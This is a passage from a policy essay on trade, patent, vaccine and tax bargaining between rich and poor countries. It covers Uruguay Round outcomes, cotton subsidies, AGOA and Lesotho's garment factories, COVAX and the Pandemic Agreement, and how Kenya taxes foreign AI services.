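| The same for the least developed countries | Least developed countries | Originally 2006, later extended to 2034, and 2033 for drug patents |

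Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974, rich countries limited how many shirts or trousers they would take from each exporter. They kept their promise to abolish these textile quotas, but slowly. Each importer could choose which products to free first, and the list included many it had never restricted. *Unequal Exchange* (Nogués 2004) finds that the early stages therefore brought much less new trade than the official percentages suggested. Almost half of the trade was due to remain under quota until the tenth year.

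Farm goods were a bigger disappointment. Governments had to replace quotas and similar barriers with tariffs and then cut those tariffs, but many inflated the starting rates. A government whose quota had raised prices as much as a 50% tariff might declare a 100% tariff. After a 36% cut, the tariff would still be 64%, giving more protection than the quota had. Nogués reports that such "dirty tariffs" were the norm, and that support for farmers in OECD countries rose from $328.7 billion in 1997 to $361.5 billion in 1999, more than six times what donors gave in aid that year. That figure includes the higher prices shoppers paid because of tariffs, and it rose partly because world prices fell. Rich countries have since made some reforms, including a 2015 agreement to abolish subsidies on farm exports.

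The patent rules moved money in the other direction. Before the Round, 48 countries, most of them developing, did not patent medicines. France introduced such patents only in 1960, Japan in 1976 and Switzerland in 1977, each when its own companies were strong enough to benefit. Weltagrarbericht's *East and South Asia and the Pacific (ESAP) Report* cites a World Bank estimate that TRIPS would bring six rich countries an extra $41 billion a year, $19 billion of it for the United States. South Korea would pay the most, $15.3 billion, and India's net loss would be $0.9 billion, so most of the money would not come from very poor countries.

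*The unbalanced Uruguay Round outcome*, by Finger and Nogués, compares the exchange to trading apples for oranges. A rich country that cuts a tariff also benefits its own shoppers, but a poor country that adopts new regulations has to pay for offices, inspectors and lawyers, and may get little back. Nogués thinks poorer countries accepted partly because their diplomats had little experience and few estimates of what the rules would cost. These countries were also under pressure. In 1988 the United States put 100% tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil refused to patent medicines, and countries that rejected TRIPS could not join the WTO.

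Supporters of TRIPS argue that stronger patents pay for research that benefits everyone. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, notes that research spending rose from 1.97% of world GDP in the mid-1990s to 2.39% in 2018–2020, though that rise could have many causes. Hémous and colleagues cite evidence that stronger patents in rich countries led to more drug research, while stronger patents in developing countries had no significant effect. In their model, TRIPS leaves developing countries worse off and the world as a whole hardly better off.

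But by the same estimate, developing countries gained more from the tariff cuts made since 1992 than they lost from TRIPS. That would make the deal worth signing for them, even though the stronger side got more. Both sides acted out of self-interest, with very little goodwill.

### Cotton

Brazil and West Africa both had a strong complaint about American cotton subsidies. The United States paid its cotton growers almost $13 billion over four seasons starting in 1999, nearly as much as the crop was worth. Brazil brought a case to the WTO in 2002, won in 2004, and won again on appeal in 2005. The United States repealed one subsidy but kept most of the rest, so in 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate.

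For 2010 Brazil was permitted about $830 million in retaliation. It published a list of American goods worth $591 million on which it would raise tariffs, including cars and wheat, and prepared to suspend American patents and copyrights as well. Weeks later the United States, which was still subsidizing its own cotton farmers, offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers if Brazil held off. When the payments stopped in 2013, Brazil renewed its threat, and in 2014 the United States paid a final $300 million. Brazil received roughly $800 million in all.

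Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali grow cotton cheaply and depend on it far more than Brazil does. In 2003 they asked the WTO's members to end cotton subsidies and to compensate the poorest producers until the subsidies ended. They put the region's direct losses from the subsidies at about $250 million a year. Oxfam estimated that American subsidies cost Mali $43 million in 2001, slightly more than it received in American aid.

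Oxfam assumed that ending the subsidies would raise the world price by about a quarter. In a later study for the charity, Julian Alston, Daniel Sumner and Henrich Brunke (2007) estimated an increase of 6% to 14%, which would have raised the income of a typical West African cotton household by 2.3% to 5.7%. The loss caused by the subsidies is therefore smaller than Oxfam's assumption implied, but it still matters to families with almost nothing to spare.

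The four countries got sympathy, promises and some aid for their cotton industries, but never the compensation they had asked for. In 2005 WTO members agreed to cut cotton subsidies faster than other farm support, but only as part of a wider deal that they never concluded. In 2018 Congress brought cotton back into the main US crop subsidy programme.

Brazil did better mainly because it could hurt American exporters. It was a large market, and its threat to patents worried drug and software companies, which had more influence in Washington than foreign farmers did. It could also afford years of litigation, which its cotton growers helped pay for. The West Africans negotiated instead of bringing their own case, though Benin and Chad took part in Brazil's as third parties. They bought too little from the United States for retaliation to have mattered even if they had won a case, and they relied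 on American aid and trade preferences that Washington could withdraw.

### Trade preferences

A rich country can also let in a poorer country's goods at lower tariffs without asking for the same in return. WTO rules allow this as an exception to equal treatment. The rich country chooses the products and the conditions, and can usually end the arrangement.

The United States passed the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) in 2000. It lets eligible countries in sub-Saharan Africa sell more than 1,800 products in America duty-free, on top of those already covered by an older scheme. In *Trade Growth under the African Growth and Opportunity Act* (2010), Garth Frazer and Johannes Van Biesebroeck compared products and countries that AGOA covered with those it did not. They found a large increase in clothing exports, smaller effects on other goods, and no sign that exporters had diverted sales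 from Europe. The gains went mostly to a few countries, such as Kenya, Lesotho, Madagascar and South Africa. Some of the early clothing exports were Chinese goods that companies shipped through Africa to avoid the textile quotas.

The president decides each year which countries qualify for AGOA. President Biden removed Ethiopia in December 2021 over human rights abuses in the Tigray war, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Congress Clears AGOA Extension Through 2028* (2026). Ethiopia's government warned that this would hurt more than 200,000 low-income families. Several foreign companies then closed or left. The war ended in November 2022, but Ethiopia was still excluded in September 2026. Biden had a serious reason, but many of the people who lost their jobs were women in garment factories who had no control over the war.

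AGOA also has to be renewed periodically, and Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025. In February 2026 Congress restored it retroactively and extended it to the end of the year, and in September President Trump signed an extension to 31 December 2028. The votes were 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, so AGOA had plenty of supporters, but few of them seem to have considered its renewal urgent. South Africa had wanted a 15-year extension, according to *US Extends African Trade Program* (2026). Meanwhile, China has extended duty-free access to 53 African countries, according to allAfrica's *The U.S. Bought Time on AGOA. Now it Needs a Strategy* (2026).

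The EU's scheme, Everything But Arms, is more reliable. Since 2001 it has let all the least developed countries export everything except weapons to the EU without tariffs or quotas, though the EU delayed full access for bananas, rice and sugar by several years. The scheme has no expiry date, and a country that leaves the UN's list of least developed countries keeps its access for another three years. The EU can withdraw access for serious human rights violations, and did so for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU in 2020, but only after a year-long investigation.

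Everything But Arms has helped Bangladesh a great deal, especially after the EU relaxed its rules in 2011 so that clothes sewn from imported fabric qualified. Lesotho has hardly used it. The IMF explains that European buyers want small batches of more expensive clothes delivered quickly, while Lesotho's factories fill large orders for basic garments and take longer to deliver them.

### Lesotho's garment factories

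Lesotho is a mountain kingdom of about two million people, surrounded by South Africa. Its factories sew jeans and other cheap clothes, many of them for American brands. AGOA made this attractive by waiving the normal American duty, which on cotton jeans is 16.6%, or $1.66 on a $10 pair. At its peak the industry employed more than 40,000 people, most of them women (Qhasho 2026, *Govt targets 70 000 textile jobs by 2033*).

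On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Lesotho, the highest for any country. The rate came from a formula:

Tariff = (US imports from Lesotho − US exports to Lesotho) ÷ US imports from Lesotho ÷ 2

In 2024 the United States bought $237.3 million of goods from Lesotho and sold it $2.8 million. The US tariff formula divided the difference by imports, which gave 99%, then halved the result and rounded it up to a tariff of 50%. The formula did not account for why the trade was so unequal. Citizen Digital's *Despite tariff reprieve, Lesotho says it is already hurting* (2025) reports that one laid-off worker had earned $167 a month, and people with that income cannot afford many American goods.

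AGOA was still in force, but it only removed the normal duty and did not stop the president from adding a new one. The tariff also exceeded the limits the United States had accepted at the WTO. Lesotho could have complained to the WTO, but if it had won and then blocked every American product, American exporters would have lost $2.8 million a year.

The United States suspended the 50% rate within days and charged 10% while governments negotiated, but the IMF found that new orders from America had practically stopped. Afri-Expo Textiles laid off 200 people, 40% of its workforce. In July Lesotho's government declared a two-year state of disaster. The United States raised the rate to 15% in August, while Kenya and Eswatini, which make similar clothes, faced 10%. When AGOA lapsed in October, the normal duty applied as well, so the total on cotton jeans was more than 30% until Congress restored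 the scheme.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs, which the WTO had been unable to do. The administration replaced them with temporary tariffs under a different law, and those expired on 29 July. allAfrica's *Relief for Lesotho As U.S. Tariffs Expire* (2026) reports that Lesotho is also not among the 60 countries facing a new round of tariffs. Its clothes now enter America duty-free again, but *Lesotho's Garment Industry Wins a Reprieve as AGOA Runs to 2028* (Ncube, 2026) reports that the buyers who cancelled their orders in 2025 have not come back.

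Employment in Lesotho's factories fell from 38,000–40,000 in 2023 to under 30,000 by October 2026. US tariffs don't explain all of the drop, because Lesotho had been losing American customers to countries such as Cambodia and Turkey since the pandemic, even when its exports entered the US duty-free. Daily Maverick's *Lesotho faces major job losses unless Trump's US tariffs are cut* (2025) reported that the head of the exporters' association feared the loss of 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. The actual loss was smaller. Many of the factories sell to South Africa instead of the United States.

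A trade preference can be very valuable even if it can be revoked. For 25 years AGOA supported the largest private industry in Lesotho, a very poor country, at almost no cost to the United States. But it attracted factories that can move quickly. An investor who needs five years to recover the cost of a spinning mill will hesitate if duty-free access is certain for only two. Lesotho now wants to sell 55% of its textile exports outside the United States so that, according to the head of its development corporation, a decision in one capital cannot disrupt its factories again.

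### Open markets and the fall in poverty

China's experience shows how valuable reliable market access can be. Until China joined the WTO in 2001, the US Congress could decide every year whether to keep normal tariff rates on Chinese goods. If it had refused, the average tariff would have jumped from about 4% to more than 30%. Congress never refused, so WTO membership removed the threat of higher tariffs but hardly changed the tariffs themselves. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimate in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017) that removing this threat explains more than a third of the growth in China's exports to America between 2000 and 2005.

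Open markets in rich countries coincided with the largest fall in poverty on record. China, Vietnam and Bangladesh sold large quantities of manufactured goods to America and Europe while hundreds of millions of their people escaped extreme poverty. This is strong evidence against the view that rich countries have only held poorer ones back.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall was due to trade. Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen found in *China's (Uneven) Progress Against Poverty* (2007) that farming did far more than industry to reduce poverty between 1980 and 2001, and that foreign trade had little short-term effect. Much of the early progress came after China let families farm their own plots. Exports probably mattered more later, when tens of millions of villagers moved to factory towns.

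In December 2001 a trade agreement between Vietnam and the United States cut the average American tariff on Vietnamese goods from about 23% to under 3%. Brian McCaig found in *Exporting out of Poverty* (2011) that poverty then fell faster in provinces whose industries got the largest cuts. Vietnam's overall growth can't easily explain the difference, since all the provinces had the same national government and reforms. The benefits came from jobs, so they depended on factories needing workers.

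Rich countries opened their markets mainly because they gained too. Shoppers got cheaper clothes and electronics, and companies found cheaper suppliers. But some of their own workers lost their jobs. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that Chinese competition led to the loss of between 2 million and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. Governments still kept their markets open for many years, which they might not have done for an aid programme that hurt so many people at home. Resentment over the losses eventually helped to elect politicians who wanted tariffs, and the mutual gains were not enough to keep markets open indefinitely.

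### The Doha Declaration and HIV drugs

Patent rules have also sometimes moved in favour of poorer countries. In 2000 drug companies charged over $10,000 per person in rich countries for a year of HIV treatment. India did not yet grant patents on medicines, because TRIPS gave it until 2005 to start, so Indian companies could legally copy the drugs. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the charity Médecins Sans Frontières a three-drug combination for $350 per person a year.

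Other governments were unsure whether they could import such copies. TRIPS lets a government issue a *compulsory licence*, which allows someone other than the patent holder to make or import a drug in return for a fee. But countries that tried to use measures like this risked legal challenges. About 40 drug companies had sued South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, and the United States had filed a WTO complaint about Brazil's patent law. After protests by AIDS campaigners embarrassed the companies and the United States, the companies dropped their case in April 2001 and the United States withdrew its complaint in June.

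At the WTO's meeting in Doha in November 2001, African countries, Brazil and India pushed for a clear statement that TRIPS allowed governments to protect public health. They had unusual leverage because rich countries needed everyone's consent to launch a new round of trade talks. The United States had also just threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic during the anthrax scare, which made it awkward to object when others did the same. The Doha Declaration confirmed that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health, and that each country could decide when to issue compulsory licences. It also let the least developed countries go without drug patents until 2016, a date that WTO members later moved to 2033.

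Governments have used the flexibilities in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, to obtain medicines. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues found 176 possible uses by 89 countries between 2001 and 2016, and governments carried out most of them (*Medicine Procurement and the Use of Flexibilities in TRIPS*, 2018). By the mid-2020s, the standard HIV treatment cost around $40 a year.

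The Doha declaration explains only part of the fall in HIV drug prices. The largest cut came nine months before it, and competition between Indian manufacturers drove most of the later ones. PEPFAR and other donors then bought the drugs in huge quantities, which encouraged those manufacturers to expand. Poorer countries gained the legal right to buy cheap copies through political pressure, but many of the purchases depended on donors' goodwill. That right has lasted longer than some of the funding. A wider patent waiver for Covid-19 vaccines proved much harder to win. If Congress cuts aid, Malawi's health ministry can still import generic HIV drugs, but it will have to find the $40 per patient per year itself.

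## Covid-19 vaccines

In early 2021 a handful of countries controlled most of the supply of Covid-19 vaccines, a new technology that the whole world needed at once. This makes the vaccines the closest recent precedent for advanced AI, except that a dose can go to only one person, while millions of people can use the same AI model. International agencies expected a shortage because rich countries had bought nearly all the vaccine in the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. In April 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was ready, they launched COVAX, a scheme to share doses.

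### The plan for COVAX

COVAX pooled its members' money, signed contracts with several vaccine makers and divided the successful vaccines among the members. Each member had a share in all the vaccines, so it was less likely than a country buying alone to be left with only one that failed. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran the purchasing, and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, coordinated deliveries.

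High-income and upper-middle-income members of COVAX paid for their own vaccines, making down payments and promising to buy enough doses for 20% of their people. Another 92 countries, which could not afford this, got free doses paid for mostly by donor governments. According to Gavi (2023), COVAX aimed to deliver up to 2 billion doses by the end of 2021: 950 million for each group of countries and 100 million for people such as refugees. COVAX chose 20% because that would cover health workers, old people and others at high risk in most countries.

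COVAX received its funding late. According to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*, it raised the $2 billion it urgently needed in 2020 but was still at least $4.6 billion short for 2021. Donors eventually gave more than $12 billion, but richer countries had placed their orders long before then.

### Why rich members also bought their own

COVAX let its self-financing members sign their own contracts with manufacturers and encouraged them to treat the pool as insurance. In an advance purchase agreement, a government pays for doses before regulators approve the vaccine and gets an early place in the queue. By mid-August 2020 the United States had secured 800 million doses and Britain 340 million, according to *COVID-19 vaccine inequity in African low-income countries*. That was about 2.4 doses per American and five per Briton. The African Union's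 joint purchases began only in January 2021. One analysis found that high-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved more than half of all doses (*A new definition for global bioethics*).

These governments wanted to vaccinate all their adults, but COVAX was offering enough for only a fifth of the population. They also didn't know which vaccines would work. Shao (2024), in *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*, argues that they were hedging against failure, since doses that last only three to six months aren't worth hoarding. Suppose a government thinks each of three vaccines has a 50% chance of success. If it orders two doses per person of each, it has an 87.5% chance of getting enough, but it ends up with six doses per person if all three work.

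Most of the leading vaccines worked, and *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* concludes that buyers had overestimated the risk of failure. Hedging against that risk explains the orders well, but it doesn't explain why most of these governments kept their places in the queue well into 2021, when they already knew they had ordered far too much.

### Deliveries in 2021

Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020. Gavi reports that COVAX doses reached people in lower-income countries 39 days after rich countries started vaccinating. India began its campaign that day, using doses made in India. COVAX's first shipment to another country arrived in Ghana on 24 February 2021, 78 days after the first British dose. Six weeks later, COVAX had reached 100 countries.

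COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In April 2021, during a severe wave of infections, India in effect banned vaccine exports, and COVAX lost hundreds of millions of doses it had expected that year. Rich countries restricted exports too. The European Union required export permits from January, and in March Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia, though the EU still exported large quantities. The United States had no formal ban, but government contracts put American orders first, and very few doses left the country in the early months.

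By the end of 2021 COVAX had delivered 957 million doses, less than half of its target, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. It came closer to its target for poorer countries, which had received 830 million of their planned 950 million doses and got the rest by mid-January. Many of these doses arrived in a rush at the end of the year, and some donated ones were close to expiry, which left clinics little time to get them to remote villages. Nigeria destroyed more than a million expired doses that December. A UNICEF official told members of the European Parliament that poorer countries had turned down over 100 million doses that month, mostly because too little shelf life remained.

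Apart from the supply problems, some countries lacked the staff, refrigerators and money to use large deliveries, and many people didn't want the vaccine. At the start of 2022, 34 of the 92 countries that qualified for free doses had vaccinated fewer than 10% of their people. By the end of that year, 54% of people across the 92 countries had completed their first course, although India's large programme raises that average.

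### How many deaths the shortfall caused

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many more lives vaccines would have saved if every country had met the official targets. For the end of 2021, COVAX's target was 20% coverage in the countries receiving free doses, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) was 40% in every country.

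The team built a model of how the virus spread in 185 countries and territories, leaving out China. They adjusted it until it reproduced each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. This gave them an estimate of how fast the virus was spreading at each point in time. They then ran the model again with more vaccinations, multiplying each country's actual rollout by whatever constant would bring it exactly to the target by 8 December 2021:

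Avertable deaths = deaths with the actual rollout − deaths with the larger rollout

| Country group | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Avertable deaths, 20% target | Avertable deaths, 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 68.8% | – | 20 |
| Upper-middle-income | 50.1% | – | 51,000 |
| Lower-middle-income | 29.8% | 76,000 | 348,000 |
| Low-income | 3.6% | 82,000 | 200,000 |
| World | 38.3% | 157,000 | 599,000 |

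Vaccines saved about 180,000 lives in low-income countries that year, and meeting the 40% target would have more than doubled that number. Worldwide, vaccines saved 19.8 million lives, and the 599,000 avertable deaths equal 3% of that total. One reason the figure is not larger is that poorer countries have young populations, and Covid-19 mostly killed old people.

These estimates are rough. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so the estimates rely on *The Economist*'s modelled figures for excess deaths. With officially reported deaths instead, the estimated number of lives saved in low-income countries is about nine-tenths lower. The model also adds doses without taking them from anyone else, and assumes that people would have behaved the same way with more vaccine available. On the other hand, it keeps each country's late start and ends before the Omicron wave, so it doesn't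 include the effects of earlier deliveries or later protection. The shortfall probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

### Patents or factories

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend parts of TRIPS until most of the world was immune. Their proposal covered patents, trade secrets and other rights over vaccines, treatments and tests. More than 100 countries supported it. The EU, Britain and Switzerland opposed it. In May 2021 the United States backed a waiver for vaccines only.

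In June 2022 the members agreed on something much weaker. For five years, developing countries may override patents on Covid-19 vaccines and export as many of the doses they make as they like. Under a compulsory licence, they normally had to keep most of the output at home. The decision did not cover treatments or tests, and it did not require companies to share their trade secrets. It also came too late to matter. The WHO had reported in May that the supply of vaccines exceeded demand, according to *The devil's in the detail*.

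Opponents of the waiver thought the real constraint was a shortage of factories, materials and people who knew how to make the vaccines. Moderna was a good example. It promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but nobody managed to copy its vaccine on a large scale. A WHO-backed laboratory in Cape Town made a small amount in early 2022 from published information, without Moderna's help. HIV pills had been far easier for Indian companies to copy, because a chemist can work out how to make a simple drug from its formula.

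Supporters could point to Biolyse, a Canadian maker of cancer drugs. In May 2021 it agreed to supply Bolivia with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine if Canada licensed production, but Canada never did. It is hard to know whether Biolyse could have delivered, because a licence would not have given it the know-how to make the vaccine.

The Serum Institute got both a licence and know-how from AstraZeneca, and its version of the vaccine accounted for over 80% of the doses India gave in 2021. That suggests a lack of know-how limited production more than a lack of licences did, at least in the first year. A waiver can stop a company from suing a competitor, but can't make it train one. Governments had their best chance to secure that training in 2020, when they could have made it a condition of their research funding and huge orders. The United States paid for much of the work on Moderna's vaccine but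 didn't require the company to share its know-how.

### The case for the rich countries

Poorer countries got Covid-19 vaccines much sooner than they had got earlier vaccines. American children started receiving the modern pneumococcal vaccine, which prevents a common cause of pneumonia, in 2000, and the first poor countries introduced it about ten years later. With COVAX, the delay was weeks or months, and it delivered nearly 2 billion doses, almost 90% of them to lower-income economies, according to Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?*. COVAX prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022, according to modelling it commissioned from Imperial College London. Rich countries paid for most of this, and without their early orders manufacturers would have built less capacity and everyone would have waited longer.

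Many people also think that a government should protect its own citizens first. In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues accept this up to a point, arguing that a government may keep vaccines until its death rate from Covid-19 is no higher than that from flu in a bad season, and must then share. By that standard, Britain was entitled to vaccinate its pensioners in January 2021, but would find it harder to justify vaccinating healthy 20-year-olds that summer, while nurses in Malawi were still waiting for doses.

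Watson and colleagues' figures give some support for rich countries' early priority, since vaccines prevented about 46 deaths per 10,000 doses in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones. But rich countries also had more effective vaccines, and the figure of 46 is an average over all doses, so it can't justify the last doses those countries gave.

India did much the same as the rich countries. Its export ban kept vaccines from people in poorer countries, and vaccination prevented an estimated 3.6 million deaths in India that year. Most governments would probably do the same in a crisis. The episode is therefore strong evidence that any country will put itself first when it controls something scarce that its people urgently need, and only weak evidence that rich countries are unusually selfish.

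### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Poorer countries do have something to bargain with, because a new disease may appear in any of them and companies need samples of the pathogen, or its genetic sequence, to develop a vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to the WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The dispute led to a deal in 2011, under which manufacturers that receive flu samples promise the WHO part of their output in a pandemic.

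The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to extend this idea to other pathogens. Under the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), countries would share samples and sequences quickly, and participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic, each manufacturer would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. At least half of that would be free and the rest sold at affordable prices. If the world's factories made 10 billion doses in a year, the WHO would get 2 billion, as many as COVAX had hoped to deliver. It would get them from the first batch onwards, instead of other countries' leftovers near their expiry date.

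If a donation arrives late or never comes, the country waiting for it can only complain. In an exchange, the country can withhold something in return, and a company that breaks its contract can face legal action. Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said in November 2026 that "no country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity" (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

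This leverage is limited, because once one laboratory publishes a pathogen's sequence, other countries lose much of their bargaining power. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had put online, without needing a sample. Manufacturers would also have to choose to take part, and a contract with a company doesn't bind the government of the country where its factory is. India's export ban stopped the Serum Institute from supplying COVAX as it had agreed to do. The Pandemic Agreement only recognises that emergency trade restrictions should be proportionate and temporary. Any country can leave the agreement with a year's notice once it has been a member for two years, and disputes go to arbitration only if both sides consent. The United States, where Pfizer and Moderna are based, left the WHO in January 2026.

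The exchange does not exist yet because negotiators have not finished the annex meant to contain its detailed rules. They missed their deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs. The African countries want each country or region to keep control of its samples and data, and want users to accept binding obligations early. The EU wants to build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several routes to access. More than 80 countries have proposed standard contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries worry that imposing full obligations from the start of research would slow it down and drive companies to get their samples elsewhere.

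The latest round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, and governments now aim to adopt the annex in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can't sign the agreement before then, and it takes effect only after 60 have ratified it. Until that happens, the WHO has such contracts only for pandemic flu. If another kind of virus spread this winter, companies making vaccines against it would owe poorer countries nothing under the new agreement.

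## The right to tax multinational companies

Poorer countries could also collect some of AI's gains themselves by taxing the companies that earn them. No foreign parliament would have to approve the money each year. But a government can tax a company's profit only where it has *taxing rights*, meaning that treaties and tax rules entitle it to tax a given share of that profit. Under the usual rules, a company with no office or staff in a country owes no corporate tax there, however much it earns from customers there. AI companies rarely need a local office, since a model running in a Texas data centre can serve customers in Nairobi.

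### An AI subscription sold in Kenya

Suppose a designer in Nairobi pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, for an AI service from an American company with no presence in Kenya. After all its costs, the company makes a profit of $72 on the sale. These taxes could apply:

| Tax | Who collects it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan corporate tax, 30% of profit | Kenya | Nothing |
| Kenyan significant economic presence tax, 3% of sales | Kenya | $7.20 |
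| Kenyan value added tax, 16% on top of the price | Kenya | $38.40 |
| US federal corporate tax, 21% of profit | United States | $15.12, before deductions and credits |

The first line is zero because a foreign company owes Kenyan corporate tax only on the profits of a *permanent establishment*, a fixed place of business such as an office (PwC, *Taxes on corporate income*, 2025). If Kenya could tax the whole profit at its normal rate, it would get $21.60. Value added tax raises more than that, but the customer pays it on top of the price, so it takes little from the company's profit.

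Kenya introduced the presence tax in December 2024 to fill this gap. The Kenya Revenue Authority's draft rules, *The Income Tax (Significant Economic Presence Tax) Regulations, 2025* (2025), make a company liable if it has even one user in Kenya, and they list artificial intelligence among the services covered. The rules treat 10% of sales as profit and tax that at 30%, so the tax is 3% of sales. An AI developer would therefore owe tax even if it spent all its income on chips and research and made no profit. A company with a profit margin of 2% would owe more than its entire profit.

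The United States has no tax treaty with Kenya, so no treaty prevents Kenya from applying this tax to American companies. Britain has a treaty that generally lets Kenya tax a British company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment in Kenya. An AI company selling from London could use that treaty to challenge the tax.

So far the sums are small. Kenya's Government Advertising Agency reports that the presence tax and the digital tax it replaced raised 1.61 billion shillings (about $12 million) in the 2025/26 budget year. That was twice as much as the year before, but less than 0.06% of the 2.84 trillion shillings in tax revenue reported in Citizen Digital's *KRA collects record Ksh.2.84 trillion as tax revenue jumps 10.6%*.

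### Rules from the 1920s

*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces the permanent establishment rule to the League of Nations, which published the first model tax treaties in 1928. Two countries could each claim the same profit, one because the company was based there and the other because it did business there. Taxing the profit twice would have discouraged trade. As a compromise, the country where the company did business could tax its business profits only if the company had a fixed base there. This was reasonable when selling abroad usually required a shop, a warehouse or a railway.

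Most of today's poorer countries were colonies when the international tax rules were first written and had no say in them. Latin American governments helped write a model treaty in Mexico City in 1943 that let the country where a company did business tax more of the profit. Three years later, a meeting in London with more European members reversed much of it. Starting in 1963, the OECD built its own model on this work, and that model became the basis for most of the world's roughly 3,000 tax treaties. A UN model from 1980 is somewhat more favourable to poorer countries, but they have to persuade a richer country to use it.

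### How much poorer countries lose to profit shifting

Companies with offices in poorer countries can often reduce their tax by moving profits on paper. Suppose a subsidiary in a country with a 30% tax rate makes $100, then pays $80 to a sister company in a tax haven for the use of a brand or some software. It reports a profit of $20 and pays $6 in tax instead of $30. The country can tax the $80 as it leaves, but tax treaties often limit the rate.

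Nobody can observe shifted profits directly, so estimates vary a lot. In *Base Erosion, Profit Shifting and Developing Countries* (2015), Ernesto Crivelli, Ruud de Mooij and Michael Keen of the IMF looked at how countries' tax bases respond to low tax rates elsewhere. They estimated that developing countries lose about $200 billion a year in the long run, or 1.3% of their GDP. Rich countries lose more money but a smaller share of GDP. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2015* found that reported profits were unusually low on foreign investments routed through tax havens, and estimated that developing countries lose about $100 billion a year.

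The low end of that range is a little over half of the aid OECD donors gave in 2025, and the high end is slightly more than all of it. But both estimates are more than ten years old, and "developing countries" includes China and Brazil, so most of the money would not go to places like Malawi. Other researchers, including Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson, have argued that common methods count some profits twice and so exaggerate the problem. Still, poorer countries seem more exposed to tax avoidance. Niels Johannesen, Thomas Tørsløv and Ludvig Wier found in *Are Less Developed Countries More Exposed to Multinational Tax Avoidance?* (2020) that companies' reported profits respond more strongly to tax differences in poorer countries.

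These figures exclude the tax that Kenya misses on the AI subscription. Under the ordinary rules, Kenya never had the right to tax the profit in that example, so the company has not shifted any profit out of Kenya.

### Pillar One and Pillar Two

In 2013 the G20 backed an OECD plan to stop profit shifting. The first round of reforms, finished in 2015, made companies report more and closed some loopholes, but did not settle how to tax companies with no local office. The OECD then invited poorer countries to join the talks. In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a two-part reform, but Kenya and Nigeria refused to sign.

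Pillar One would have given some taxing rights to the countries where customers live, whether or not the company had an office there. It covered only companies with sales above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, roughly a hundred in the world:

Profit moved to customers' countries = 25% × (profit − 10% of sales)

An AI company with sales of $50 billion and a profit of $20 billion would have $15 billion of profit above the 10% margin. Pillar One would let the countries where its customers are tax a quarter of that, or $3.75 billion. If Kenyans accounted for 0.1% of its sales, Kenya could tax $3.75 million of profit, and at 30% would collect about $1.1 million. Kenya's present 3% tax on sales would collect $1.5 million from the same company, and it also applies to smaller and unprofitable companies. Governments that joined Pillar One had to give up digital services taxes, so the deal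 could have left a country like Kenya with less.

In 2023 the OECD estimated that Pillar One would raise between $17 billion and $32 billion a year worldwide, and that low- and middle-income countries would gain the most relative to their existing corporate tax revenue. Oxfam calculated in 2021 that 52 developing countries would together gain only about 0.025% of their GDP.

Pillar One needed a new treaty, which could take effect only when countries with enough of the affected companies had ratified it. The treaty needed 600 of the 999 points in its scoring system, and the United States had 486, so it could not take effect without US ratification. That required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which was never likely. Brazil, Colombia and India also objected to parts of the text. Governments missed the June 2024 deadline for signing it, and on his first day back in office President Trump declared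 that the whole OECD deal had no force in the United States.

Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15% on multinational groups with annual sales of at least €750 million. Countries could put it into their own laws, so it didn't need a treaty. If a group pays less than 15% in one country, three rules determine who collects the difference:

1. The country where the group earned the profit can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax.
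2. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share it.

Companies in Kenya's special economic zones, for example, pay only 10% tax for their first ten years. Kenya can now charge the largest groups a top-up tax of 5 percentage points, money that another government could otherwise collect. Tongola, in *KRA moves to enforce 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies*, reports that Kenya's revenue authority has begun to enforce the tax. It covers only subsidiaries and offices in Kenya, so it would raise nothing from the seller of the AI subscription.

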